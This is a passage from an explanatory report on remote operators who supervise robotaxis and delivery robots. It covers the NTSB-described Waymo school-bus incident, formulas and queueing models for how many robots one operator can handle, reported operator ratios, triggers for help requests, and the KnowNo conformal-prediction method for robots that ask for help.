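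An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 tests that assurance. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching a bus from the opposite direction on a street with no central barrier. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

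The car then sent its operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, other drivers passed the bus. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none hit anyone.

The car was right to stop, and it broke the law only after an operator advised it. Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances. The incident does show that a robot can follow bad advice. McNamara writes that a Waymo car can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe, but this safeguard fails if the car doesn't recognise the guidance as unsafe. Here the operator answered a question about what the car was looking at. If the operator had suggested a path instead, the car could have checked it for obstacles.

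That difference probably explains why no check stopped the car. Software can test a path against its sensor data and reject it if someone is in the way. But here the lane may have been clear, and the reason to wait was a legal rule that applied only if the bus signals were active. Once the software accepted that they were not, it had no rule requiring it to wait. This is an inference, because the NTSB has not yet said how the car weighed the answer.

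Markey's office also asks whether the operator had an American driving licence and whether the picture they saw was out of date. The operator was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 ms. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation.

A robot can guard against operator mistakes by weighing an answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software estimates a 95% chance that the signals are active and that operators give the wrong answer to 1% of such questions. After a "No", there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are active, because the operator's 1% chance of being wrong is not far below the software's 5%. If the software had estimated a 50% chance, the chance after a "No" would be 1%. So a robot that was nearly certain before it asked should stay where it is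 or ask a second operator. The calculation assumes that people and software make mistakes independently. Low sun that hides the lights from both would make a wrong "No" more likely.

The wording of the question can also help. If the car had asked the operator to confirm that the lights were off and the stop arms folded, a careless "No" would have kept it waiting. The car could have moved only after the operator confirmed both conditions, though a careless "Yes" would still have been dangerous.

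The NTSB's account, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary, and investigators are still working out the probable cause. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore goes further than the agency has. Investigators have since added another case, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

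Such incidents can also happen without an operator's mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct software that could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping, and told NHTSA that it had finished the update in November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The NTSB has described the operator's role only in the 12 January incident, so the share of incidents that involved bad advice is unknown.

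In January, before the NTSB described the wrong answer, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that no collisions had occurred and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). By November, Waymo was also saying that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny (2026), in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*. Waymo did not explain in either statement why the operator answered "No" or why the car acted on that answer.

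### Powers for the delivery fleet

The 40 delivery robots send about 80 requests an hour, which take an operator an average of 60 seconds each. Suppose 48 need only an answer or an approval, at 30 seconds each, and 24 need a path, at 75 seconds each. Another 6 need a fixed movement, at 100 seconds each, and the last 2 need eight minutes of direct driving each. The average is still 60 seconds, but the two drives take up a fifth of the time operators spend on requests.

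The company could save that time by forbidding direct driving, but somebody would then have to walk to those two robots. At 20 minutes a visit, this would take 40 minutes of staff time an hour instead of 16, and the robots would block the pavement for longer. The labour saved is enough to justify letting operators drive.

The operator's remote driving also needs safety limits. If the robots normally travel at 3 mph, one under remote control would move 2 m during a half-second signal round trip and a second of reaction time, enough to carry it off the kerb. At 1 mph it would move 67 cm. The company could therefore cap remote driving at 1 mph, keep the bumper sensors on throughout, and send someone on foot if the way out runs close to the road.

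The operator's answers and paths need limits too. On the pavement, a robot can rely on the operator's answer that a sheet is safe to drive over, because a mistake would do little harm. But it should start to cross a road only if its own sensors also show that the road is clear, however sure the operator is.

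## Working out how many robots one operator can supervise

The delivery fleet's neglect time of 30 minutes and interaction time of 60 seconds set an upper limit on its fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working. The fleet could reach that limit only if no two robots needed help at the same time. In practice several ask at once, so the company also has to work out how long they would wait.

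### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's attention demand, which is how much of a person's attention goes into instructing it. A robot that works alone for its neglect time (NT) and then needs help for its interaction time (IT) uses IT/(NT + IT) of an operator's time. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into all of it:

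FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

In the formula NT/IT + 1, NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can help while the first one works alone, and the 1 is the first robot itself (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*). For the delivery fleet, the formula gives 30/1 + 1 = 31 robots.

An operator could supervise 31 robots only by working without a break, and only if each robot stopped just as the operator finished with the previous one. Thirty-one is therefore an upper limit, and a real team has to stay some way below it.

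The ceiling also depends on what performance the company accepts. Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as the expected time before an ignored robot's performance falls below a threshold, which the designer chooses. Suppose the delivery robots tend to slow down and hesitate for ten minutes before they stop. If the company tolerates this, the neglect time is 30 minutes. Otherwise it is 20 minutes, and the fan-out drops to 21.

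*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since anyone last attended to it. A remotely driven robot can be very effective but fails almost as soon as the driver looks away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective but works equally well whether or not anyone is watching. A robot following waypoints lies in between, and its effectiveness drops after it reaches the last one. Crandall and colleagues add that neglect time is shorter in cluttered places with many possible routes, so a figure measured on wide suburban pavements may not hold in a city centre.

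The formula assumes that all the robots are alike. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help all the others. If thirty reliable delivery robots each need one minute of help, a faulty robot that joins them fails this test if it works for only five minutes at a time. An operator could supervise the faulty robot with at most five reliable ones, so the company would do better to repair it.

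### Measuring the two times

Neglect time is hard to measure when a person has only one robot, because they may keep watching it unnecessarily. Crandall and colleagues therefore gave people a second task and measured how the robot's performance fell while they ignored it and recovered while they helped it. They applied the method in simulation and with real robots. In an earlier test planned by Goodrich and colleagues, a person drives a robot around the top floor of a building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. Completing more subtractions indicates that the robot leaves more of the person's attention free.

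This method can forecast the fan-out of a whole team using only one robot. It can also show a loss of performance that the basic formula leaves out. When operators return to a neglected robot, its performance may keep falling while they work out what has happened, so they have to return before performance reaches the threshold.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe how to measure fan-out and a robot's activity time, and then calculate the interaction effort from the two. Activity time is how long the robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. Researchers can find the fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. According to Nickerson and Skiena (2005) in *Attention and Communication*, Olsen and Wood showed that additional robots eventually contribute little in search tasks.

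Working backwards like this can reveal operator time that wasn't captured with a stopwatch. Suppose the delivery company finds that giving one operator more than 16 robots doesn't increase deliveries. With a neglect time of 30 minutes, the formula implies an interaction time of 30/15, or two minutes, twice what the control room recorded. Operators might spend some of the extra minute recalling where a robot was going or planning what to do about it. Olsen and Wood count both switching between robots and planning as interaction time.

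Nickerson and Skiena point out that Olsen and Wood left safety out of their analysis. That is reasonable for a search, where an operator can abandon a stuck robot and concentrate on those making progress, but a delivery company cannot leave a robot blocking a wheelchair ramp.

Fan-out also depends on what operators are allowed to do, because some kinds of help take much longer than others. Nickerson and Skiena cite an experiment in which remote-driving interventions averaged 161 seconds. If every request from the delivery fleet took that long, the fan-out would fall from 31 to about 12. Nickerson and Skiena warn against generalising from a single study and say a better interface might shorten the interventions, but they doubt that an operator can drive one robot while monitoring others.

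### Robots that wait and robots that nobody notices

The basic formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They count both the time a robot waits because the operator is busy with another one and the time it waits because the operator hasn't realised it needs help, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. IT already includes the time operators need to get their bearings after turning to a robot. The delivery company's 60 seconds include it too, so adding it separately would count it twice.

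With two operators sharing all 40 robots, requests wait an average of 48 seconds (see the queue calculation below). The formula gives 1,800/(60 + 48) + 1, or about 18 robots per operator. If the robots could not ask for help, and an operator took an average of two more minutes to notice a stopped robot, the figure would drop to about 9.

The revised formula lowers the estimate of how many robots an operator can supervise to account for the time robots spend waiting. A waiting robot does not use up the operator's time, so the result doesn't show how many robots would keep an operator fully occupied. Cummings and Mitchell present it as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction. The formula also doesn't calculate the wait time, which depends on how many robots and operators there are.

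To find out how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Nine had experience as pilots. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The drones flew themselves, while the person adjusted routes and schedules and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire.

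Three people used each of four planning displays. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. With the fourth, most automated display, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Operators' loss of awareness caused far more delay than queueing did. Drones that needed attention waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but an average of 264 seconds while the operator was doing nothing about the problem or anything else. For example, operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area without redirecting it. Once an operator had selected a drone with a problem, sending a solution took an average of 82 seconds.

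When Cummings and Mitchell put these waits into the formula for the harder sessions, estimated capacity fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. People did badly with the display that recommended schedule changes, spending their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and overlooking drones that needed attention. Operators in a control room could overlook robots in the same way if they are given route planning to do between requests.

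The experiment gives better evidence about the causes of waiting than about the size of the loss. Only three people used each display, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Everyone supervised four drones, so the capacity estimates come from the formula, not from trials with more drones. Unlike these drones, the delivery robots send a request when they stop. This should remove most of the unnoticed waiting, except when a robot fails to detect that it is in trouble.

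Cummings and Mitchell also cite several earlier studies in which people's performance declined markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To allow for this, the number of robots given by the basic formula can be multiplied by 0.7. An operator who would be busy all the time with 31 delivery robots should therefore supervise no more than about 21.

### Working out the wait

Engineers have long used the same mathematics for telephone exchanges and call centres. The model treats operators as servers and help requests as callers. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the standard formula, called Erlang C, which gives the chance that every operator is busy when a new request arrives.

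The 40 robots send 80 requests an hour. One operator can handle 60, so a single operator would fall steadily further behind. Two operators can handle 120, so they would be busy 80/120, or 67%, of the time.

A request has to wait when both operators are busy. On average, 80/60, or 1.33, operators are at work. If the likelihood of having no requests in the control room is given a weight of 1, then having exactly one has a weight of 1.33. Having two or more, which keeps both operators busy, has a weight of (1.33²/2) × 1/(1 − 0.67), or 2.67. The weights add up to 5, so both operators are busy 2.67/5, or 53%, of the time, and the same share of requests has to wait.

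While both operators are busy, they together finish 120 requests an hour and 80 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 40 an hour. A request that has to wait therefore waits 1/40 of an hour on average, or 90 seconds. Since only 53% of requests wait, the average over all requests is 0.53 × 90, or 48 seconds.

With three operators, the weights are 1 for no requests, 1.33 for one, 0.89 for two, and 0.71 for three or more. All three operators are busy 18% of the time. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of 36 seconds, so the average wait across all requests is 6.5 seconds.

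If two operators each look after their own 20 robots, each gets 40 requests an hour and is busy 67% of the time, as before. But now 67% of requests have to wait, for an average of three minutes. The average wait across all requests is two minutes.

| Arrangement for 40 robots | Time each operator is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
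| Two operators with 20 robots each | 67% | 67% | 120 s | 34% |
| Two operators sharing all 40 | 67% | 53% | 48 s | 14% |
| Three operators sharing all 40 | 44% | 18% | 6.5 s | 0.6% |

The model overstates the waits because it uses a constant rate of 80 requests an hour, although stopped robots make no new requests. Correcting for this gives waits of about 33 seconds instead of 48 for two operators sharing the fleet, about 5 seconds instead of 6.5 for three sharing it, and about 76 seconds instead of 120 for two operators who each supervise their own robots.

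With the basic fan-out of 31 robots per operator and requests arriving at random, the corrected model predicts that each request would wait about four minutes on average. The operator would still be idle 11% of the time, because sometimes every robot would be working.

Uneven handling times, in contrast, lengthen the wait. The delivery fleet's requests include two eight-minute drives an hour, which make its handling times more uneven than the exponential distribution assumes. For operators with their own robots, this raises the uncorrected average wait from 120 to about 146 seconds, because a single drive delays every request behind it. For two operators sharing the fleet, a standard approximation gives about 58 seconds instead of 48. A company with real records should therefore use its own spread of handling times, since the average alone can give a misleading estimate.

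The model also assumes that requests for help arrive at random. Nickerson and Skiena consider vehicles that need a remote driver at every roundabout, so the operator knows in advance when each one will need attention. The dispatcher can then space the vehicles so that no two are at a roundabout at the same time, or have one pull over until the operator is free. They prove that the best spacing for vehicles on different routes becomes very hard to compute as the number of vehicles grows, but a workable spacing is enough. A dispatcher could do the same for delivery robots that meet the same difficult crossing on every trip. When several robots unexpectedly need help at once, for example because they all reach the same new scaffolding, waits are longer than the model predicts.

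### Sharing robots or dividing them up

When two operators share their robots, requests wait less, even though neither operator does more work. If each operator has separate robots, a request often waits for one operator while the other is idle. Sharing prevents this because whichever operator is free can take the request.

Operators with their own robots can get to know a neighbourhood, which may help them answer faster. The saving has to be large to make up for the longer queue. By the uncorrected model, each of the two operators would have to cut the average handling time from 60 to 46 seconds to bring the wait down to 48 seconds. Familiarity with the streets might save that much time on path drawing, but is unlikely to do so on a simple question about a plastic sheet. The company could get some of the same benefit by sharing the robots and showing every operator notes about the place.

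Waymo and Tesla both share operators among vehicles. McNamara writes that Waymo's operators return to a general pool after each request and take the next one from any vehicle. According to Steakley, Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect only to the vehicles that the company's software assigns them. Nalevanko explains that Zoox can transfer sessions between its centres when one centre gets too busy.

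A pool of operators has less capacity than its size suggests if some of them cannot take every request. Waymo matches each request with an operator who is trained and certified for it, and only certain staff in the United States handle the most complex cases. Such rules can improve the answers, but each one splits the queue. If only one of the delivery company's two operators were allowed to drive, a robot that needed driving might have to wait for that person while the other was free.

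Larger pools of operators cope much better with uneven demand. With 400 delivery robots and 20 operators, each operator would still have 20 robots and be busy 67% of the time, but the average wait would drop from 48 seconds to about half a second. With only 15 operators, or about 27 robots each, the average wait would still be only about 20 seconds, but the operators would be busy 89% of the time, well above the level at which Cummings and Mitchell say performance suffers. Waiting time therefore limits how many robots each operator can supervise in a small fleet, but in a large fleet the limit is the operators' workload.

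For the 40 robots, the choice between two and three operators is closer than it looks from the waiting times. A third operator saves about 41 seconds on each of 80 requests an hour, or 55 minutes of robot time. Correcting for stopped robots brings the saving closer to 35 minutes, so the company would be paying for an hour of a person's work to gain less than an hour of a robot's. That is worth it only if waiting does other harm, such as robots blocking the pavement or food going cold.

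Breaks may determine how many operators are needed. May Mobility gives its operators a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, DuPuis writes. In the delivery example, requests arrive at 80 an hour and one operator can finish only 60. If one of two operators takes a 10-minute break, about three more requests arrive during it than the other can handle, on top of any already waiting. The delivery company therefore needs two people working at all times, and a third who covers breaks and otherwise helps with the queue.

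### Independent robots and swarms

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 drones, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. Adams and colleagues studied one person supervising a swarm of about 100 robots in OFFSET, a DARPA programme. The operators were doing different jobs, so these numbers are compatible.

The basic formula applies only to independent robots. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and the performance of one doesn't depend on the others. Delivery robots are independent in this sense because each carries a particular customer's order. If one stops, somebody has to help it, however many other robots are nearby.

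In a swarm, the operator can give one order to a whole group and leave software to divide the work among its members. The operator's workload therefore depends on the number of groups, or separate decisions, to manage rather than the number of robots. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 robots form five groups and each group needs a one-minute order every ten minutes. The orders take up five minutes in every ten. If each robot needed its own order just as often, the operator would have 100 minutes of work in every ten.

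A swarm can also lose a few members and still finish its task. If one robot searching a building gets stuck, another can search its room. The operator may never have to find out what went wrong, so the stuck robot takes no interaction time. But dependence between robots can create work that the formula leaves out, for example when two robots have to arrive at a door together and one is late.

The size of a swarm is therefore a poor guide to how many delivery robots or robotaxis one person could supervise. Some group commands would still help a delivery company. For example, an operator could close a flooded street to all 40 robots at once and prevent a dozen separate requests for help.

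Results for independent robots differ mainly because the robots need different kinds of attention. An operator who has to steer can manage only a few robots, fewer than one who just changes a route now and then. In Robinson and colleagues' search missions, operators could do both and had just three or four robots each. Researchers also judge success differently. In a search, another robot may be worth adding if it contributes something to the total, while a robotaxi company has to look after every passenger.

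### The ratios that companies report

Waymo has about 43 vehicles per operator, and two Chinese robotaxi companies have given investors their own figures. WeRide reported 40 for 2025 and Pony.ai has 20, according to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine that cites the newsletter *AV Market Strategist*.

| Company | Vehicles per operator | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
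| Waymo | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by operators on duty, February 2026 |
| WeRide | 40 | Company's figure for 2025; 10 a year earlier |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Local figure in 2026 |
| Pony.ai | 20 | Company's figure, reported in 2026 |

None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey stated a ratio, although he had asked for their policies on it. McNamara calls Waymo's ratio confidential. The figure of 43 is therefore an outside calculation, and WeRide and Pony.ai may not count vehicles and operators in the same way.

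Elektroniktidningen considers the ratio a measure of how mature the technology is, though it notes that Waymo and WeRide work in different places and that their services probably differ in many details. The rise from 10 to 40 in a year that WeRide reports probably reflects robots that need less help, but a company can also raise its ratio by letting vehicles wait longer. Using the same software, the delivery fleet has 20 robots per operator with two operators and about 13 with three. WeRide's figure for Saudi Arabia also shows how much one place can differ from the average.

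It also matters which vehicles are counted, because parked cars send few requests. Waymo reports four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If the cars average 20 mph, including stops at lights, about 1,200 are driving at any moment, which makes 17 moving vehicles per operator instead of 43. The speed is an assumption, and at 15 mph the answer would be about 23, but either figure describes the operators' work better than a ratio based on the whole fleet.

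Measuring operator time per trip avoids the problem of counting vehicles. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of operator time a week, or about 42 million seconds. Waymo provides over 400,000 trips a week, so there are at most about 106 seconds of operator time per trip, including time spent waiting for work. If operators are busy no more than 70% of the time, they spend at most about 74 seconds working per trip.

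The 106 seconds could reflect very different rates of requests. If each request took ten seconds, the operators could handle up to ten on every trip. They could also be handling one long problem every few trips and have most of the day free. They also spend some of their time checking that cars are clean or empty, and talking to police and passengers after a collision. The total is therefore an upper limit on how much remote work the fleet needs, but it doesn't show how often its cars ask for help.

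A ratio based on operators on duty also understates how many people a company has to employ. Interiano writes that Aurora's operators alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, which averages 42 hours. On that pattern, keeping one operator on duty day and night takes four people, not counting cover for breaks, holidays and illness. If the delivery company ran around the clock with two operators on duty, it would need to employ at least eight, or one for every five robots.

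To compare two fleets fairly, an outsider would need to know how many robots were working, how many requests operators answered per robot-hour, how long each request took to handle and how long the robots waited. All of these depend on what triggers a request, and unnecessary requests also take up operators' time. If a quarter of the fleet's 80 requests were false alarms that took as long to handle as the rest, removing them would let two operators supervise about 53 robots with the same average wait.

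## Choosing the signals that call an operator

The delivery fleet's 80 requests an hour cover only the problems the robots' software detects. A robot that mistakes wet cement for pavement sends no request and keeps driving until it gets stuck or somebody notices. The company therefore has to decide who should watch for trouble and what should trigger a request.

### Watching for rare events

An attentive person can notice almost any problem, including ones the designers never considered, but few people stay attentive for long. Since Mackworth's experiments with radar operators in the 1940s, psychologists have found that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, an article on partially automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and a decline is more likely when signals are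 rare and the task demands little. Both conditions hold when an operator watches reliable robots.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They detected 30% fewer hazards by the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly. They found the watching demanding and stressful, so the decline did not come simply from relaxing.

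The size of the effect varies across studies. Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports a drop of up to 21% in a follow-up experiment. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which tested air traffic controllers, cites an earlier finding of a 15% drop within 30 minutes. In *Mind the road*, a driving simulator study, responses to hazards did not slow overall, and slowed only slightly over time when the car drove itself.

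None of these experiments tested someone supervising a fleet. A fleet operator is busier than a passenger in an automated car and has less time to look at each robot. In the delivery example, two operators spend 67% of their time on requests. If each also watches the video feeds of 20 robots for five seconds apiece, one round takes 100 seconds of watching. With a third of their time free, they see each robot for five seconds every five minutes. Even a perfectly vigilant operator would not see a robot stray into the road between two looks.

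The operator also has to divide attention among the feeds. *Attune* lists four influences on where people look: how conspicuous something is, how likely they think an event is there, how much it matters, and how much effort it takes to look. An operator may overlook a robot driving smoothly down the wrong street because it isn't conspicuous and they don't expect trouble from it.

### Waiting for requests or stepping in

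A robot can check itself many times a second without getting tired, but it can only report what its software detects. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) compared relying on the robots' calls for help with having an operator watch as well, using three robots that fitted a beam between two connectors. In one arrangement, the operator worked on something else with the robot screens switched off and helped only when a sound alerted them. In another, the operator watched throughout and could also step in unasked.

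The robots succeeded in 75% of attempts alone and in 96% when an operator controlled everything. Full operator control took 1.5 to 2 times as long as any other arrangement. Success generally rose with the operator's involvement, but for one of the two operators, answering requests did not improve on the robots' success rate alone. Sellner and colleagues explain that requests bring little gain if the robots detect few of their failures. The same operator was slightly slower on average when free to step in, possibly because of unnecessary interventions, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both operators were members of the project, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

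Sellner and colleagues recommend relying on robots' requests for help if the robots detect their errors reliably and operators have other teams to look after. They recommend that the operator also watch and step in if the robots miss most failures. A delivery company cannot have operators watch constantly, so it needs robots that request help with the problems they detect and a separate monitoring program that uses different information to check for the problems they miss. Operators should still be able to step in unasked, but they should watch in short spells at risky moments, such as a robot's first crossing on a new route.

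Designers also have to keep the operator and the software from competing for control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports tests of a system in which either the operator or the software could switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving. The software decided when to switch using a running measure of performance. In simulation, the system improved navigation and reduced the operator's workload compared with letting only the operator switch. But with a real robot, the operator and the software conflicted over control. A signal meant to call an operator should therefore not take control away from one who is already driving.

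### Fixed rules

The simplest signals compare one measurement with a fixed limit. A bumper switch detects a collision, and a position reading outside the permitted area shows that the robot has entered a restricted zone. Engineers can test these rules easily and explain afterwards why the robot did or did not request help. However, the rules catch only problems the designers foresaw, and only if the measurement is right. If a robot's position estimate is off by ten metres, the robot can enter a restricted zone without triggering a request.

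The monitoring program in the control room has to detect a lost link, because a disconnected robot cannot send a request. The robot can transmit a short message every second, and the program can alert an operator if several in a row fail to arrive. The program also has to check that the camera pictures change, because these messages can keep arriving when the picture is frozen.

A robot with a low battery often doesn't need an operator. The search robots that Robinson and colleagues tested returned by themselves when their batteries ran low. A delivery robot should compare its remaining charge with the charge it needs to get home. Suppose the trip home takes 12% of the battery and the company wants 5% in reserve. A robot with 18% can turn back by itself, while one with 10% should call for someone to collect it.

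### Lack of progress

A robot can detect that it is stuck without identifying the cause. Its software might call the operator if the robot has moved less than half a metre in 30 seconds, has tried the same manoeuvre several times, or has got no closer to its destination in three minutes. If the robot is exploring, the software can measure how much of the ground covered in the last few minutes is new.

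Such signals catch many kinds of failure, including those that the robot's other software misinterprets. They can also call an operator unnecessarily, for instance when a robot is waiting at a busy crossing. They miss a robot that is making steady progress towards the wrong place, and they come too late if the first failed attempt does damage.

Sellner and colleagues used two signals to decide when to call the operator. The first was a time limit for each attempt, equal to the average time for that task plus a margin based on how much earlier times had varied. The second compared how long the robot and the operator would each probably take to finish the task, based on records of their past attempts. The estimate took account of how often the robot had already failed, because one failure made another more likely.

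A simplified version works for the delivery fleet. When two operators share the fleet, a request waits 48 seconds on average and then takes 60 seconds, or 108 in total. Suppose a robot can spend 30 seconds trying to squeeze past a bin, with probability *p* of success, and asks for help if it fails. The expected time is 30 + (1 − *p*) × 108 seconds, which is less than the 108 seconds for asking immediately if *p* is above 30/108, or about 28%. If the chance of success is 60% on the first attempt, 40% on the second and 10% on the third, the robot should try twice and then ask. This calculation counts only the robot's time, leaving out the operator's time, which would favor more attempts, and the risk of scratching a parked car, which would favor fewer.

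### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

A robot can call an operator before it gets stuck if its software estimates how uncertain each decision is. One method uses an ensemble, a group of models trained on different parts of the same data. The robot proceeds if, for example, five models all output a steering angle of about 10 degrees, and it calls an operator if their outputs vary widely.

Disagreement between models catches cases where the training data doesn't show clearly what to do. It also causes unnecessary requests for help when there are several good options. If three models steer left round a lamp post and two steer right, disagreement is high although either way would work. Disagreement also misses mistakes that all the models share. If none of the training data included wet cement, all five may steer the robot across it.

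A single model can also report low confidence. A common measure is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its confidence over the possible answers:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Two answers at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, while 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits. A request based on entropy is reliable only if these probabilities are, and a model can assign 99% to a wrong answer.

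Software can also measure how much the current sensor data differs from the training data, regardless of the model's output. This can catch the first snowfall or a new kind of barrier. But unfamiliar sights are often harmless, and Christmas lights across a street may trigger dozens of unnecessary requests. It is more dangerous when the software misses a hazard because it looks familiar, such as wet cement that looks just like the dry pavement in the training pictures.

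Each of these signals needs a threshold above which the robot asks for help. If engineers set it by intuition, they won't know how often the robot will act wrongly without asking. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from past cases with known answers.

### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that applies conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The following example explains the method using the delivery fleet and invented figures.

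Suppose the company wants its robots to consider the correct action in at least 90% of unclear scenes. It collects 99 such scenes, called calibration cases, from past trips. For each scene, the language model proposes four actions and the software adds a fifth option, "something else". A person marks the correct option. The model then gives each option a confidence score, with the five scores totaling 100%.

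Each case gets a score of 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct action, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. For example, 80% confidence gives a score of 0.2, and 10% gives 0.9.

The company sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In general, with *N* cases and a permitted error rate of *ε*, it takes the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Here that position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, then in a new scene the robot keeps every action with a score of 0.75 or less, which means a confidence of at least 25%.

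| Possible action | Confidence at a plastic sheet | Confidence at a parked bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 55% | 4% |
| Go round on the left | 30% | 85% |
| Wait | 10% | 8% |
| Turn back | 4% | 2% |
| Something else | 1% | 1% |

Two actions remain at the plastic sheet, so the robot asks an operator to choose between them, but only one remains at the bicycle, and the robot carries it out. The robot would also ask an operator for help if no action reached 25%.

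The threshold works because the score of a new scene of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 old scores. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th lowest old score, in which case the robot keeps the correct action. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A worse model produces higher calibration scores, so the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often.

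For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration case by the step where the model's confidence in the correct action was lowest, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They also tighten the threshold because a small set of calibration cases may be unrepresentative by chance. With 400 cases, they are 99% sure that the promised success rate holds for the set they collected. Labelling those cases took about 1.5 hours for tasks with one step and 4 hours for longer ones.

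### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all scenes, including those where an operator helps, so the robots' unaided choices may be correct less than 90% of the time. If the robots ask for help in 60 of 100 scenes and act alone in the other 40, all ten permitted errors could fall among those 40, and a quarter of the unaided choices would be wrong. The average can also hide a dangerous type of scene. For example, the robots could be nearly always right about bicycles but often wrong about plastic sheets.

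The main assumption is that new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so calibrating on summer scenes gives no guarantee in snow. Ren and colleagues also assume that the language model receives a correct description of the objects present, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly. The guarantee therefore does not cover mistakes like that of the Waymo operator who answered "No" about the school bus.

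In simulation tests with three kinds of ambiguous instruction, KnowNo came closer to the target success rate of 85% than the other methods. It was then tested on two real robots. One was an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were given to the language model. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls, one of them metal.

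The comparison method, Simple Set, adds actions in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. The researchers set that level so that both methods made the same number of planning errors in simulation.

| Experiment and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
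| Sorting food, 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

Asking for help nearly doubled the number of completed sorting tasks, and calibration required fewer requests than Simple Set to do this. But the robots asked for help at least once in 92% of sorting trials. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates do not predict how often a delivery robot would ask. In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The 85% target applied only to the plans.

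Ren and colleagues also tried the kitchen instructions with GPT-3.5, an older language model that tended to favour whichever options came last on the list. It still met the planning target, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A company paying operators would therefore first notice a poor model through their heavier workload.

### Newer versions of the method

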